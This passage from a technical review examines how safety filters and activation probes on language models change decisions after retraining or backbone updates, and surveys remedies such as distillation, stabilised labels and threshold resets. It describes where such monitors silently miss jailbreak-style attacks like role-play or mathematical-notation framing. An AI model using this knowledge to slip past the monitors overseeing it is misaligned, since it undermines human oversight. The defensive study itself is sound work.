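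$$L = \mathrm{CE}(A; S_A) + \mathrm{CE}(B; S_B) + \lambda\, L_{\text{cons}}$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The consistency term $L_{\text{cons}}$ is the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training works as follows:

1. Draw the two bootstrap samples from the training set.
2. Take a small batch of examples from each sample and run both networks on both batches.
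3. Compute each network's cross-entropy on the batch from its own sample.
4. Compute the divergence between the networks on each batch, average the two values and multiply by $\lambda$.
5. Adjust both networks to reduce the total loss, then repeat from step 2 with new batches.

The finished classifier averages the two networks' predictions. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is the same as bagging with two models. Training takes about twice as long as for one network, whether or not $\lambda = 0$.

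To choose $\lambda$, Prastalo and Jablonka tried six values from 1 to 300 on BACE. They picked the largest that lost no more than two points of accuracy, which was 300, and used it for the other eight datasets. The median reduction in churn was 65%. Twin-bootstrap did better than bagging with two models on seven of those eight datasets, and better than bagging with five on five of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points, but it fell by 7.1 points on MOF-thermal, so the low churn there is not much of an improvement.

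Like bagging, twin-bootstrap benefits from seeing more than one sample of the same training set. One variant removes this advantage by giving both networks the same bootstrap sample, and it still lowered churn by an average of 5.3 points, or about 40%, across 11 datasets. This may be the study's best evidence that penalising disagreement helps with new data, and it goes against the paper's conclusion that a remedy has to vary the data. Twin-bootstrap itself lowered churn by 7.7 points on the same datasets. Giving the two networks entirely separate data lowered it by 10.1 points, but reduced accuracy by more than five points on two datasets. An ordinary penalty on large weights had no detectable effect on churn at any strength tested.

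The method failed on pretrained networks until Prastalo and Jablonka retuned it. They fine-tuned ChemBERTa, a language model that reads molecules written as text, on six of the datasets. With $\lambda = 300$, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points, and on three datasets churn rose by 10 to 16 points. On BBBP, the model gave every molecule the same label, which brought churn close to zero. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, a pretrained image network lost 26 points of accuracy.

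The same selection rule gave $\lambda = 10$ for the pretrained networks. At that setting, accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary training, and churn fell by 55% on Waterbirds. With ChemBERTa, churn fell by 76% on BBB-Martins but by only 9% to 28% on the other five datasets. Developers also tend to build safety filters by fine-tuning language models, so the smaller reductions are probably a better guide to how much churn would fall in those filters.

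The selection rule would be dangerous for a safety filter. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a filter that allows every input loses at most one point of accuracy, so the rule would accept it. A developer should require that the filter still catches as many harmful inputs at the same false-positive rate.

### Sending unstable decisions to human review

Retraining can also show which decisions are likely to change, so that people can check them. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test molecules by how much retrained networks disagreed about them. The top 30% of molecules accounted for 48% to 83% of the changes between the ten networks when the ranking used one extra retraining, and 58% to 100% when it used all ten networks. In the paper's summary, the higher range is given for a single extra retraining, but the appendix shows that it requires all ten networks. The higher range is also optimistic because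 the same ten networks were used both to rank the molecules and to measure the changes.

Ranking inputs by the uncertainty of one network takes less compute than ranking them by churn. For a yes/no filter, an input is more uncertain the closer its score is to 0.5. The top 10% of molecules ranked by uncertainty accounted for 21% to 47% of the changes, compared with 25% to 60% when ranked by churn. Reviewing uncertain inputs therefore gives much of the benefit without any retraining.

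A large platform could not review 30% of its traffic, but it could train one extra copy of its filter and review only the inputs on which the copy and the deployed filter disagree. If the deployed filter, the copy and the next version are independent runs of the same procedure, this catches half of the decisions that the next version will change. Whenever the next version disagrees with the deployed filter, the copy is equally likely to match either one. With four extra copies, reviewing every input on which any copy disagrees with the deployed filter catches 94% of the changes on inputs that half of the runs flag, and 67% on inputs that one run in ten flags. Reviewers still won't see the mistakes that all the runs share.

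Cooper and colleagues combine bagging with a rule for when to abstain. A majority vote alone gives an essentially arbitrary answer when 101 models split 51 to 50. Their method abstains unless two randomly chosen models agree at least 75% of the time, which means that at most 14 of 101 models can differ from the majority. On Old Adult, a census dataset, the error rate was close to 40% on the cases where the method abstained and 8% on the rest, compared with 17% for single models. However, the rule can leave many cases undecided. On COMPAS, almost half the test cases would fail the 75% requirement.

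### Text classifiers and larger networks

No study seems to have measured churn between toxicity, spam or malware filters trained on different samples of the data. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) resampled the people who had labelled Wikipedia comments and trained 30 toxicity classifiers, ten each on labels from men, from women and from a balanced mix. The paper compares the classifiers' sensitivity and specificity, but these measures don't show how often two classifiers disagreed about the same comment.

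The closest results on text come from Liu, P.V.S and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stability with Continuous Data Updates*. They trained classifiers on consumer complaints, programming questions, customer feedback and news stories. For each task they made ten training sets, each missing a different random 1% of the data, and used the same random seed for every run. Two classifiers trained on different sets gave different labels to between 6% and 22% of test texts, depending on the task and the type of network.

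The missing examples may not be the main cause of the disagreement. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight by a single bit caused nearly as much disagreement as a new seed, so any small change to the data might have had a similar effect here. Voting among five models reduced average churn by 39% to 46%. These tasks have between 6 and 77 classes, and a filter with only two may churn less.

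Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, directly compared the effects of seeds and data by training models with several seeds on each of several resampled datasets. They measured variation in predicted probabilities, not how often decisions changed. For a small language model fine-tuned on 120,000 news articles, the variation due to data was 0.42 times the variation due to seeds. The ratio was between 0.21 and 0.55 on three image datasets.

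In the chemistry experiments, by contrast, the data seemed to matter more than the seed. Dataset size can't fully explain the difference, because one of Jain and Bates's image datasets had only 900 training examples, and its ratio was 0.55. Their resampling method may explain part of it, because they gave every example a random weight instead of leaving some out, and a network that fits all its training examples can learn each one whatever its weight.

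*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that resampling the data caused the most variation in overall scores, and that changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. But resampling changed the test set as well as the training set, and the paper attributes much of the variation to the test set's limited size. The result is therefore weak evidence about decisions on individual inputs.

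Bagging may not be the best choice for a large filter. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) found in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* that bootstrap ensembles of deep networks had no benefit over simpler baselines. Running five models also takes five times as much computation for every message. Before using bagging, a developer should measure how much churn comes from changing the seed on the same data. If seeds cause most of the churn, averaging models trained with different seeds should remove much of it, and every model can still learn from every known attack.

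## Adding new threats to a deployed filter

When a developer adds examples of a new threat, they compare the updated filter with the one already in use, because users and other systems rely on the current filter's decisions. The update should change some of those decisions, so the developer has to check whether each change is for the better or worse.

### Wanted changes and negative flips

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, use this formula for the rate of negative flips, the inputs that the old filter got right and the new one gets wrong:

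$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i\,]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of input $x_i$. In a safety filter, a negative flip is either a harmful input that the retrained filter no longer flags or a harmless one that it newly flags. The labels have to follow the current policy, because flagging something the policy newly prohibits is a wanted change.

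For a yes/no filter, negative flips and corrected errors together make up churn $C$, and they differ by the change in the error rate, so

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{C + e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}}{2}$$

When the error rates are equal, half of all churn consists of negative flips.

Retraining can introduce new errors even when it raises overall accuracy. In *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, Krisiloff (2019) retrained a malware classifier at the security company FireEye on its original data plus the files it had recently misclassified. Accuracy on later files rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new version misclassified 246 files (0.12%) that the old one had classified correctly. By the formula above, it corrected the old version's errors on about 0.35% of files, so roughly a quarter of the changed decisions were negative flips.

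### Six updates to a production guardrail

The most detailed record of such updates comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's guardrail, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that went into production on 30 March 2026, and six updates for threats that got past it between April and June. Three were ways of disguising a harmful request, and three were categories of harm missing from the training data.

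Each update works as follows:

1. Staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half benign. For a new category of harm, all the benign ones are about the same topic, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to flag the topic itself.
3. The deployed guardrail classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example it gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the rest.
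4. The system fine-tunes the base model afresh on the new examples and all those it kept from earlier rounds.
5. It deploys the result if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise it adds a stage of reinforcement learning or writes new examples.

The last two steps are the main protection against losses. The table shows F1 on prompts from Sangfor's own traffic.

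| Version | Threat added | F1 on it, before and after | Largest fall on an earlier added threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 → 96.7 | – |
| v2 | Misinformation about territory | 24.6 → 99.0 | 0.54 |
| v3 | Misinformation about physical safety | 70.0 → 99.2 | 0.55 |
| v4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 → 98.6 | 0.33 |
| v5 | Role-play framing | 87.3 → 98.4 | 0.40 |
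| v6 | Mathematical notation | 68.7 → 97.0 | 0.83 |

The gambling update caught more harmful prompts, while the role-play update mainly reduced false positives. The original guardrail caught only 152 of the 357 harmful gambling prompts, and version 4 caught 353. On role-play, the original already caught 1,227 of 1,260 harmful prompts, but it also flagged 430 of 643 benign ones. Version 5 flagged 11 of the benign prompts.

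F1 shows only the net effect of an update on earlier threats. On gambling, it fell from 99.03 in v5 to 98.20 in v6, which works out to an increase from 7 errors to 13 among 756 prompts. At least six of the 13 errors were therefore negative flips, but the scores don't show how many were newly missed threats and how many were false alarms.

Ming and colleagues also tested each version on attacks from three published methods. These test sets contain only harmful prompts, so there can be no false alarms, and the share caught is $F_1/(2-F_1)$. That gives the following numbers of attacks caught:

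| Version | Classical Chinese (of 500) | Role-play (of 529) | Mathematical notation (of 500) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v0 | 299 | 369 | 278 |
| v1 | 443 | 395 | 321 |
| v2 | 423 | 405 | 274 |
| v3 | 474 | 451 | 298 |
| v4 | 449 | 421 | 295 |
| v5 | 435 | 508 | 315 |
| v6 | 444 | 499 | 429 |

Each fall in the table is the minimum number of attacks that a new version stopped catching, because newly caught attacks may have offset other losses. Version 2 missed at least 47 attacks in mathematical notation that v1 had caught, and v4 missed at least 30 role-play attacks that v3 had caught. The guardrail had not yet been updated for either threat. But it had been trained on classical Chinese since v1, and v4 still missed at least 25 classical Chinese attacks that v3 had caught. Version 5 lost at least 14 more, although its F1 on Sangfor's own classical Chinese prompts rose by 1.18 points.

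Some of this may be ordinary churn from retraining, since each version starts again from the base model. Before v6, the counts for mathematical notation go up and down without any relevant training, which is consistent with this. Training each version several times would test this explanation.

The reinforcement learning stage, which only v1 and v5 needed, reduced the losses further. Before that stage, v5 scored 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than v4 on all four earlier threats. Afterwards, it scored no more than 0.40 points lower on any of them. During the same stage, F1 on mathematical notation, which was not yet part of the training, fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

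The deployment rule would have allowed much larger losses. For a filter with no false alarms, a fall in F1 from 99 to 94 means it catches 89% of attacks instead of 98%. The rule also compares each version only with the one before, so small falls could add up over many updates. A better rule would limit lost catches and new false alarms separately, counting them input by input. It would also need large test sets. Sangfor's test set for misinformation about physical safety has only 128 harmful prompts, so even if an update lost none of them, the true rate of lost catches could be as high as 2.3%.

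An update takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 under the earlier manual process. Faster updates close gaps sooner, but more frequent updates create more opportunities for negative flips.

### Changes in a public moderation service

Customers of a moderation service often can't compare versions before an update. The Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, gave no access to earlier versions of its model. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that its maintainers said they could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice.

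In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used the service to rescore about 99,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of web text fragments that its creators had scored with the same service by September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 lost their toxic label and 232 gained one, so churn was between 10% and 11%.

Many of these changes seem to have been improvements. Some of the largest drops in score were for sentences about arthropods, internet-connected devices and an Indonesian football club whose name includes an English sexual term. The largest increases were mostly for prompts with obscene words that the old version had scored low. But these are the most extreme cases, and without human labels for the rest we can't calculate a negative flip rate. The average score also fell from 0.29 to 0.19, so some prompts may have crossed the threshold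 because the whole scale had shifted.

Perspective's scores could also change quickly. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had used them for less than six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored texts. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 of 37 models, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A platform could rescore a fixed set every day and check its threshold whenever the scores change.

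### Training towards the deployed filter

A developer with access to the old filter can use it to train the new one. The simplest way is to continue training the old filter. FireEye's classifier was a sum of 1,000 decision trees. When Krisiloff kept these and added 100 more, negative flips fell from 0.12% to 0.05% of files, with accuracy at 99.34%.

This seems to work less well for neural networks, where further training can change every weight. In experiments by Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, starting from the old weights lowered churn on the image dataset CIFAR-10 only from 52.0% to 47.6%. (This is a different Jiang from the one who compared disagreement with test error.)

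**Stabilised labels.** Cormier and colleagues change the training labels instead. Let $y$ be 1 for harmful and −1 for benign, and let $f(x)$ be the old filter's score on the same scale, with a threshold of zero. The developer scores every training example with the old filter, replaces its label with

$$\tilde y = \begin{cases} \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the old filter was right} \\ \varepsilon\, y & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

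and trains the new filter to predict $\tilde y$. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.5$, a harmful example that the old filter scored at 0.6 gets the label 0.8, and one that it missed gets 0.5. The new filter therefore learns corrections from weaker labels.

This reduced churn by 14% to 46% on three datasets with three training methods each, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary retraining. It also made improvements easier to confirm. In one case, the chance that 100 labelled disagreements would show that the new classifier was better rose from 42% to 87%. The extra computation is small, since the old filter scores the training data only once.

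A longer version prepares the first filter for later updates. The developer trains 30 classifiers in a row, each on a random 80% of the data with a few input features removed and stabilised towards the one before. The developer then stabilises the first deployed filter towards the last of these classifiers. This raised the average reduction in churn from about 25% to 28%, which hardly seems worth 30 extra training runs for a large filter.

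**Distillation.** Jiang and colleagues blend the correct label with the old filter's score on every example, including those it got wrong. For a yes/no filter, let $y$ be 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, let $g(x)$ be the old score between 0 and 1, and let $h(x)$ be the new one. The target and the loss are

$$t_i = \lambda\, y_i + (1-\lambda)\, g(x_i)$$

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,t_i \log h(x_i) + (1-t_i)\log(1-h(x_i))\,\big]$$

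A smaller $\lambda$ keeps the new filter closer to the old one. Jiang and colleagues prove that a weighted average of the true probabilities and the old scores gives the lowest loss for a given limit on average divergence from the old scores. Using blended targets trains the filter to approximate this average. The limit restricts how far scores move, but it doesn't directly restrict how many decisions change.

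They trained old models on 1,000 examples and new ones on the same examples plus 1,000 more, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For each method, they picked the setting with the least churn among those at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. Distillation reduced churn by 20% to 96% on 12 tabular datasets, with a median of about 39%, and by 28% to 44% on 12 image datasets. On a phishing dataset, churn fell from 4.4% to 2.9%. Distillation beat an adapted version of Cormier and colleagues' labels on all 24 datasets. The main drawback is tuning, because they trained a model for each of nine values of $\lambda$.

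**Margin-preserving training.** Ricci and colleagues study image classifiers that gain new classes, which resembles adding a category to a filter that names the type of harm. They first train an ordinary reference model on all the classes. While training the final model, they add a constant to the raw score of every new class. This makes the new classes easier to predict, so the network has to learn higher scores for the old classes to compete. Removing the constant after training leaves the old classes with an advantage. The full loss is

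$$L_{\Delta} + \lambda\, L_{\text{FD}}(\text{old model}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{FD}}(\text{reference model})$$

where $L_\Delta$ is the usual loss with the added constant, and each $L_{\text{FD}}$ penalises distance from another model's outputs, with extra weight on examples which that model got right.

The method reduced negative flips by about a third to a half. The overall error rate hardly changed, but this hides a cost. Half the classes were new, so the error rate on those follows from the overall rate and the rate on old classes:

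| Test | Training | Negative flips, old classes | Error, old classes | Error, new classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 9.2% | 28.4% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | Margin-preserving | 6.1% | 24.7% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 14.0% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Margin-preserving | 9.3% | 34.3% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained network | Ordinary | 7.1% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
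| CIFAR-100, pretrained network | Margin-preserving | 3.3% | 15.2% | 23.9% |

Errors on the new classes rose by three to five percentage points in every test. In a safety filter, the new class would be the threat that prompted the update. The method also requires training a second model and tuning the constant for each dataset.

### How the old filter's errors survive

Training towards the old filter also preserves its mistakes, and a new threat is by definition something it gets wrong. Suppose it gives a harmful prompt the score $g$, below the threshold $\tau$. The distillation target for that prompt is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)g$, which reaches the threshold only if

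$$\lambda \ge \frac{\tau - g}{1 - g}$$

For $g = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, $\lambda$ must be at least about 0.44. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the target is 0.37, so a filter that learned its targets perfectly would still let the prompt through. If the developer then distilled from that filter in the next update, the target would rise to 0.56 and the new filter would catch the prompt, but mistakes that nobody has labelled could last much longer.

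Stabilised labels avoid this problem because $\varepsilon y$ always has the correct sign. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that churn at equal accuracy rose steadily on two datasets, including the phishing one, as they replaced old scores with true labels on examples the old model had misclassified. An uncertain old score can be more informative than a single noisy label. But the new examples in that study came from the same population as the old ones. When a filter has not been trained on a kind of attack, its low score reflects only that gap in training, so there is little reason to copy it. It would make sense to use true labels for examples of the new threat and blended targets for everything else.

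Methods that change the importance of examples treat misclassified ones in opposite ways. Krisiloff gave less weight to files that the old classifier had misclassified, while Sangfor keeps every example that its guardrail gets wrong. The lower weights reduced FireEye's negative flips to 0.09% and raised accuracy to 99.38%, possibly because some of the misclassified files were mislabeled. For a new threat with carefully checked labels, Sangfor's approach seems safer.

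### Predicting which decisions will flip

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether a developer can identify unstable inputs before an update. They trained a set of equally good models on the old data and marked every test input on which any two disagreed. They then checked how many of the decisions that flipped after the update were on marked inputs. The data covered income, credit and mortgages.

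When the update added the last 5% of the data, 73% to 91% of the flipped decisions were on marked inputs. When it doubled the data, 44% to 68% were. For a standard network on the income data, the method marked fewer than 5% of inputs, yet these included 73% of the flips after the small update. But the added data came from the same population as the old data. If every old model confidently passes a new kind of attack, the method will mark none of those prompts and give no warning that an update will change decisions on them.

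In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared several signals that might predict which of a language model's answers would get worse after an update. The signals included how confident each version was and how far the update had shifted the model's outputs. In tests on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, no signal worked best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely helped.

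A filter's verdict is most like an answer to a multiple-choice question. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the old model's confidence was a fairly good guide to negative flips in five updates between similar models. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, its confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, meaning that a question that later flipped had a 74% to 84% chance of receiving lower confidence than one that didn't. The new model's confidence did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, but this fell to 0.59 to 0.63 when Sheng and Lu included questions the old model had got wrong. Low confidence is also common when both versions are wrong, and a developer can't distinguish those cases from negative flips without labels.

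Once a new filter exists, the changed decisions are easy to find, but it is harder to tell which filter's decision is right. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model, which repairs some negative flips but also undoes some corrections. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain. It was 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems in the benchmark.

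## Replacing the model that a filter reads

A filter's decisions can change even if its developer doesn't change the filter. Probes, for example, are small classifiers that read the internal states of the chatbot's own language model. When the provider updates that model, the same prompt produces different internal states, so an unchanged probe can give the prompt a different score.

### How a probe works

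A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. A typical probe averages the vectors from one layer over the prompt's tokens. It then computes the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

where $z(x)$ is the averaged vector with each number put on a standard scale. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled prompts.

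Probes need little extra computation because they read internal states that the language model computes anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best designs did about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into Gemini.

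If an update moves a prompt's vector by $\Delta(x)$, the score changes by $w \cdot \Delta(x)$. Only movement along $w$ affects the score, so a large change in the vector can leave the score almost unchanged. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

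Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse probes within these model families. This conclusion is about ranking, but a probe can rank prompts as well as before and still flag many more of them.

### What 16 model updates did to the flag rate

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how many more benign prompts a filter flags after the model it reads is updated. They trained linear probes on 4,000 labelled prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then switched to an updated model without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to nine billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which makes 18 comparisons.

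They count a filter as stricter if its false-positive rate at least doubled and as laxer if the rate fell by half or more. In the first phase, eight of nine filters became stricter and none became laxer. In the second phase, two of nine became stricter and one became laxer. The table shows eight of the 18 comparisons.

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
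| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
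| Tülu 3 8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat models | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives the ratio as 17.4 rather than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged it over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that comparison and changed by no more than that in any of the other 17 comparisons.

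Churn can't be smaller than the change in the flag rate. In the first row, at least 14% of decisions on benign prompts and 39% on harmful ones changed. In the last row, at least 37% of decisions on harmful prompts changed, probably nearly all from flagged to not flagged.

The two phases are hard to compare because they differ in several ways. Most updates in the first phase turned a base model into a chat model, and the probe read plain text both before and after the update. The second phase mostly covered later updates to chat models, with each prompt in the model's own chat format. Shire and Kim also chose the second set of updates, but not the first, by a rule fixed in advance. For a chatbot provider, the most relevant cases are probably the four updates from one released chat model to the next, all in the second phase. Across those four, one filter became stricter, one became laxer, and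 two stayed within a factor of two.

Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt. This time, no filter became stricter, and the one for the Llama chat models became laxer. The reading position may not be the only cause, because this variant also used newly selected layers and probe settings.

Some changes to a deployed model are harmless. Running the same Mistral weights on a different type of GPU altered the internal states slightly, but the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value. Fine-tuning on safety data had a much larger effect. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate of the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on ordinary instructions. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful. They trained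 only one model on each dataset, but if the result holds generally, updates meant to make a chatbot safer could disturb its filters the most.

### Why the ranking can stay the same

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. If an update raises every benign score by 1.3, the old threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 15% of benign prompts.

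Now suppose harmful scores follow a bell curve of the same width, centred at 2. AUROC is 0.92, and the filter catches 37% of harmful prompts. If the update raises harmful scores by 1.3 as well, the differences between harmful and benign scores stay the same, so AUROC does not change, but the filter now catches 83% of harmful prompts. These figures are close to those for the first Mistral update.

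A change in spread matters too, because the threshold is far out in the tail of the benign scores:

| Change in benign scores | False-positive rate at the old threshold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.0% |
| Mean up by 0.5 | 3.4% |
| Mean up by 1.3 | 15.2% |
| Mean down by 1 | 0.04% |
| Standard deviation up by 20% | 2.6% |
| Mean up by 0.5 and standard deviation up by 20% | 6.4% |

The relative effect is smaller when the target rate is higher. Raising all scores by 1.3 multiplies the false-positive rate by about 7 at a 5% target, compared with 15 at a 1% target. In the actual comparisons, five filters became stricter at a 5% target and ten did at a 1% target.

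Shire and Kim's own model uses the mean and spread but doesn't assume a bell curve. It takes each benign prompt's old score $x$ and moves it to

$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it. The share of moved scores at or above the old threshold is the modelled false-positive rate.

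In the second phase, they tested this on 63 combinations of update and layer. They set the criteria for success before they had any scores. The modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90% of cases, but most of those rates were easy to match because they had hardly moved. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close enough in 17, and a version that used only the mean was close in nine. The model also needs the new mean and spread of the same prompts whose rate it calculates, so it can explain a change after an update but can't forecast it.

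### Checking a probe after an update

AUROC is a common way to check whether an old probe still works. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) used it to test unchanged probes on two models after quantisation and light fine-tuning. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning cases, depending on the method, but in only about 2% of the quantisation cases. These losses are much larger than those in the 18 comparisons above. The models, data and probes all differ, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

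A large fall in AUROC is a good reason to replace a probe, but a steady AUROC is weak evidence that the old threshold still works. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to 156 combinations of update and layer from their first phase. The criteria detected 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Comparing the number of stored benign prompts that reached the old threshold before and after the update detected 94%, but also raised a false alarm in 11% of the other cases.

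### Resetting the threshold

The repair is simple and needs no new labels if the developer has kept the text of the benign prompts used to set the original threshold. The developer runs them through the updated model, scores them with the old probe, and picks the lowest threshold that at most 1% of them reach. In the bell-curve example, the threshold moves from 2.33 to 3.63.

In the first phase, resetting the threshold with 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is much less exact, because only about ten of the 1,000 prompts determine where the threshold goes. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign examples needed:

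$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

Here $p$ is the target rate and $r$ is the relative margin of error at about 95% confidence. At a 1% target, 1,000 prompts give a margin of 63%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. A margin of 25% requires 6,400 prompts, and a margin of 10% requires 40,000. A target of 0.1% requires ten times as many prompts for the same margin.

The stored prompts also have to resemble current benign traffic. If users have started asking about new topics, a threshold that flags 1% of the old prompts may flag a different share of the new ones.

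Resetting one threshold doesn't help customers who have chosen their own. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, instead rescales the scores of every new release so that a score of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.5 to 0.1%. In a test on credit card fraud, the actual rates were within a relative 2.3% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%.

Neither method guarantees that the filter still catches as many harmful prompts as before. After the first Mistral update and a reset, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 39.6% to 35.1% in one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% in the other. For the other first-phase updates, the share was close to its old level or higher. Duan's harmfulness probes lost more, with the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-positive rate falling by a median of ten percentage points across all updates.

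### The same flag rate with different decisions

Even if a reset restores both the false-positive rate and the detection rate, the filter may flag different prompts. In this small example, the developer wants to flag two of five benign prompts:

| Prompt | Old score | New score | Old model, threshold 2.0 | New model, threshold 2.0 | New model, threshold 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
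| A | 2.6 | 3.5 | flag | flag | flag |
| B | 2.3 | 2.9 | flag | flag | pass |
| C | 1.8 | 3.3 | pass | flag | flag |
| D | 1.1 | 2.2 | pass | flag | pass |
| E | 0.4 | 1.5 | pass | pass | pass |

The update raises the number of flags from two to four, and the reset brings it back to two. But the filter now passes B and flags C, reversing two of the five original decisions. No threshold can restore all five, because C now scores higher than B.

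A reset restores every old decision only if every prompt the old filter flagged now scores higher than every prompt it passed. This condition holds if an update moves all scores by the same amount, as in the bell-curve example. AUROC can't be used to check the condition because it compares harmful prompts only with benign ones. Benign prompts can change order among themselves without changing AUROC much.

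Even small changes in the order of scores matter at a 1% flag rate. Suppose the old and new scores of benign prompts both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.99. After the threshold is reset, about 15% of the benign prompts that the old filter flagged would pass, and an equal number of others would be flagged instead. With a correlation of 0.95, about a third would change. Overall churn on benign prompts would still be below 0.7% because so few of them are flagged. Decisions on harmful prompts would change more often because more of those prompts score near the threshold. If the filter catches half of them and their scores also have a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of the decisions on them would change.

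Shire and Kim report flag rates, not agreement on individual prompts. For the first Mistral update, detection was 39.6% before and 35.1% after a reset, so the filter's decision could have changed on anywhere from 5% to 75% of harmful prompts. A developer who measures churn should include stored harmful prompts, even though a reset doesn't need them.

### Retraining the probe

The developer could instead train a new probe on the updated model's internal states. This requires the labelled training prompts, including harmful ones, and helps when the old probe has become worse at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones. In 42 cases that Duan examined, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models' internal states still separated harmful from benign prompts, but along a slightly different direction.

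When the old probe's ranking of prompts is intact, retraining can recover little. Shire and Kim found that retraining changed AUROC by a median of 0.002. A retrained probe also needs a new threshold, and its new weights can reorder prompts that the old probe would have kept in order. It therefore makes sense to reset the old probe's threshold first and retrain only if the filter still catches too little harm.

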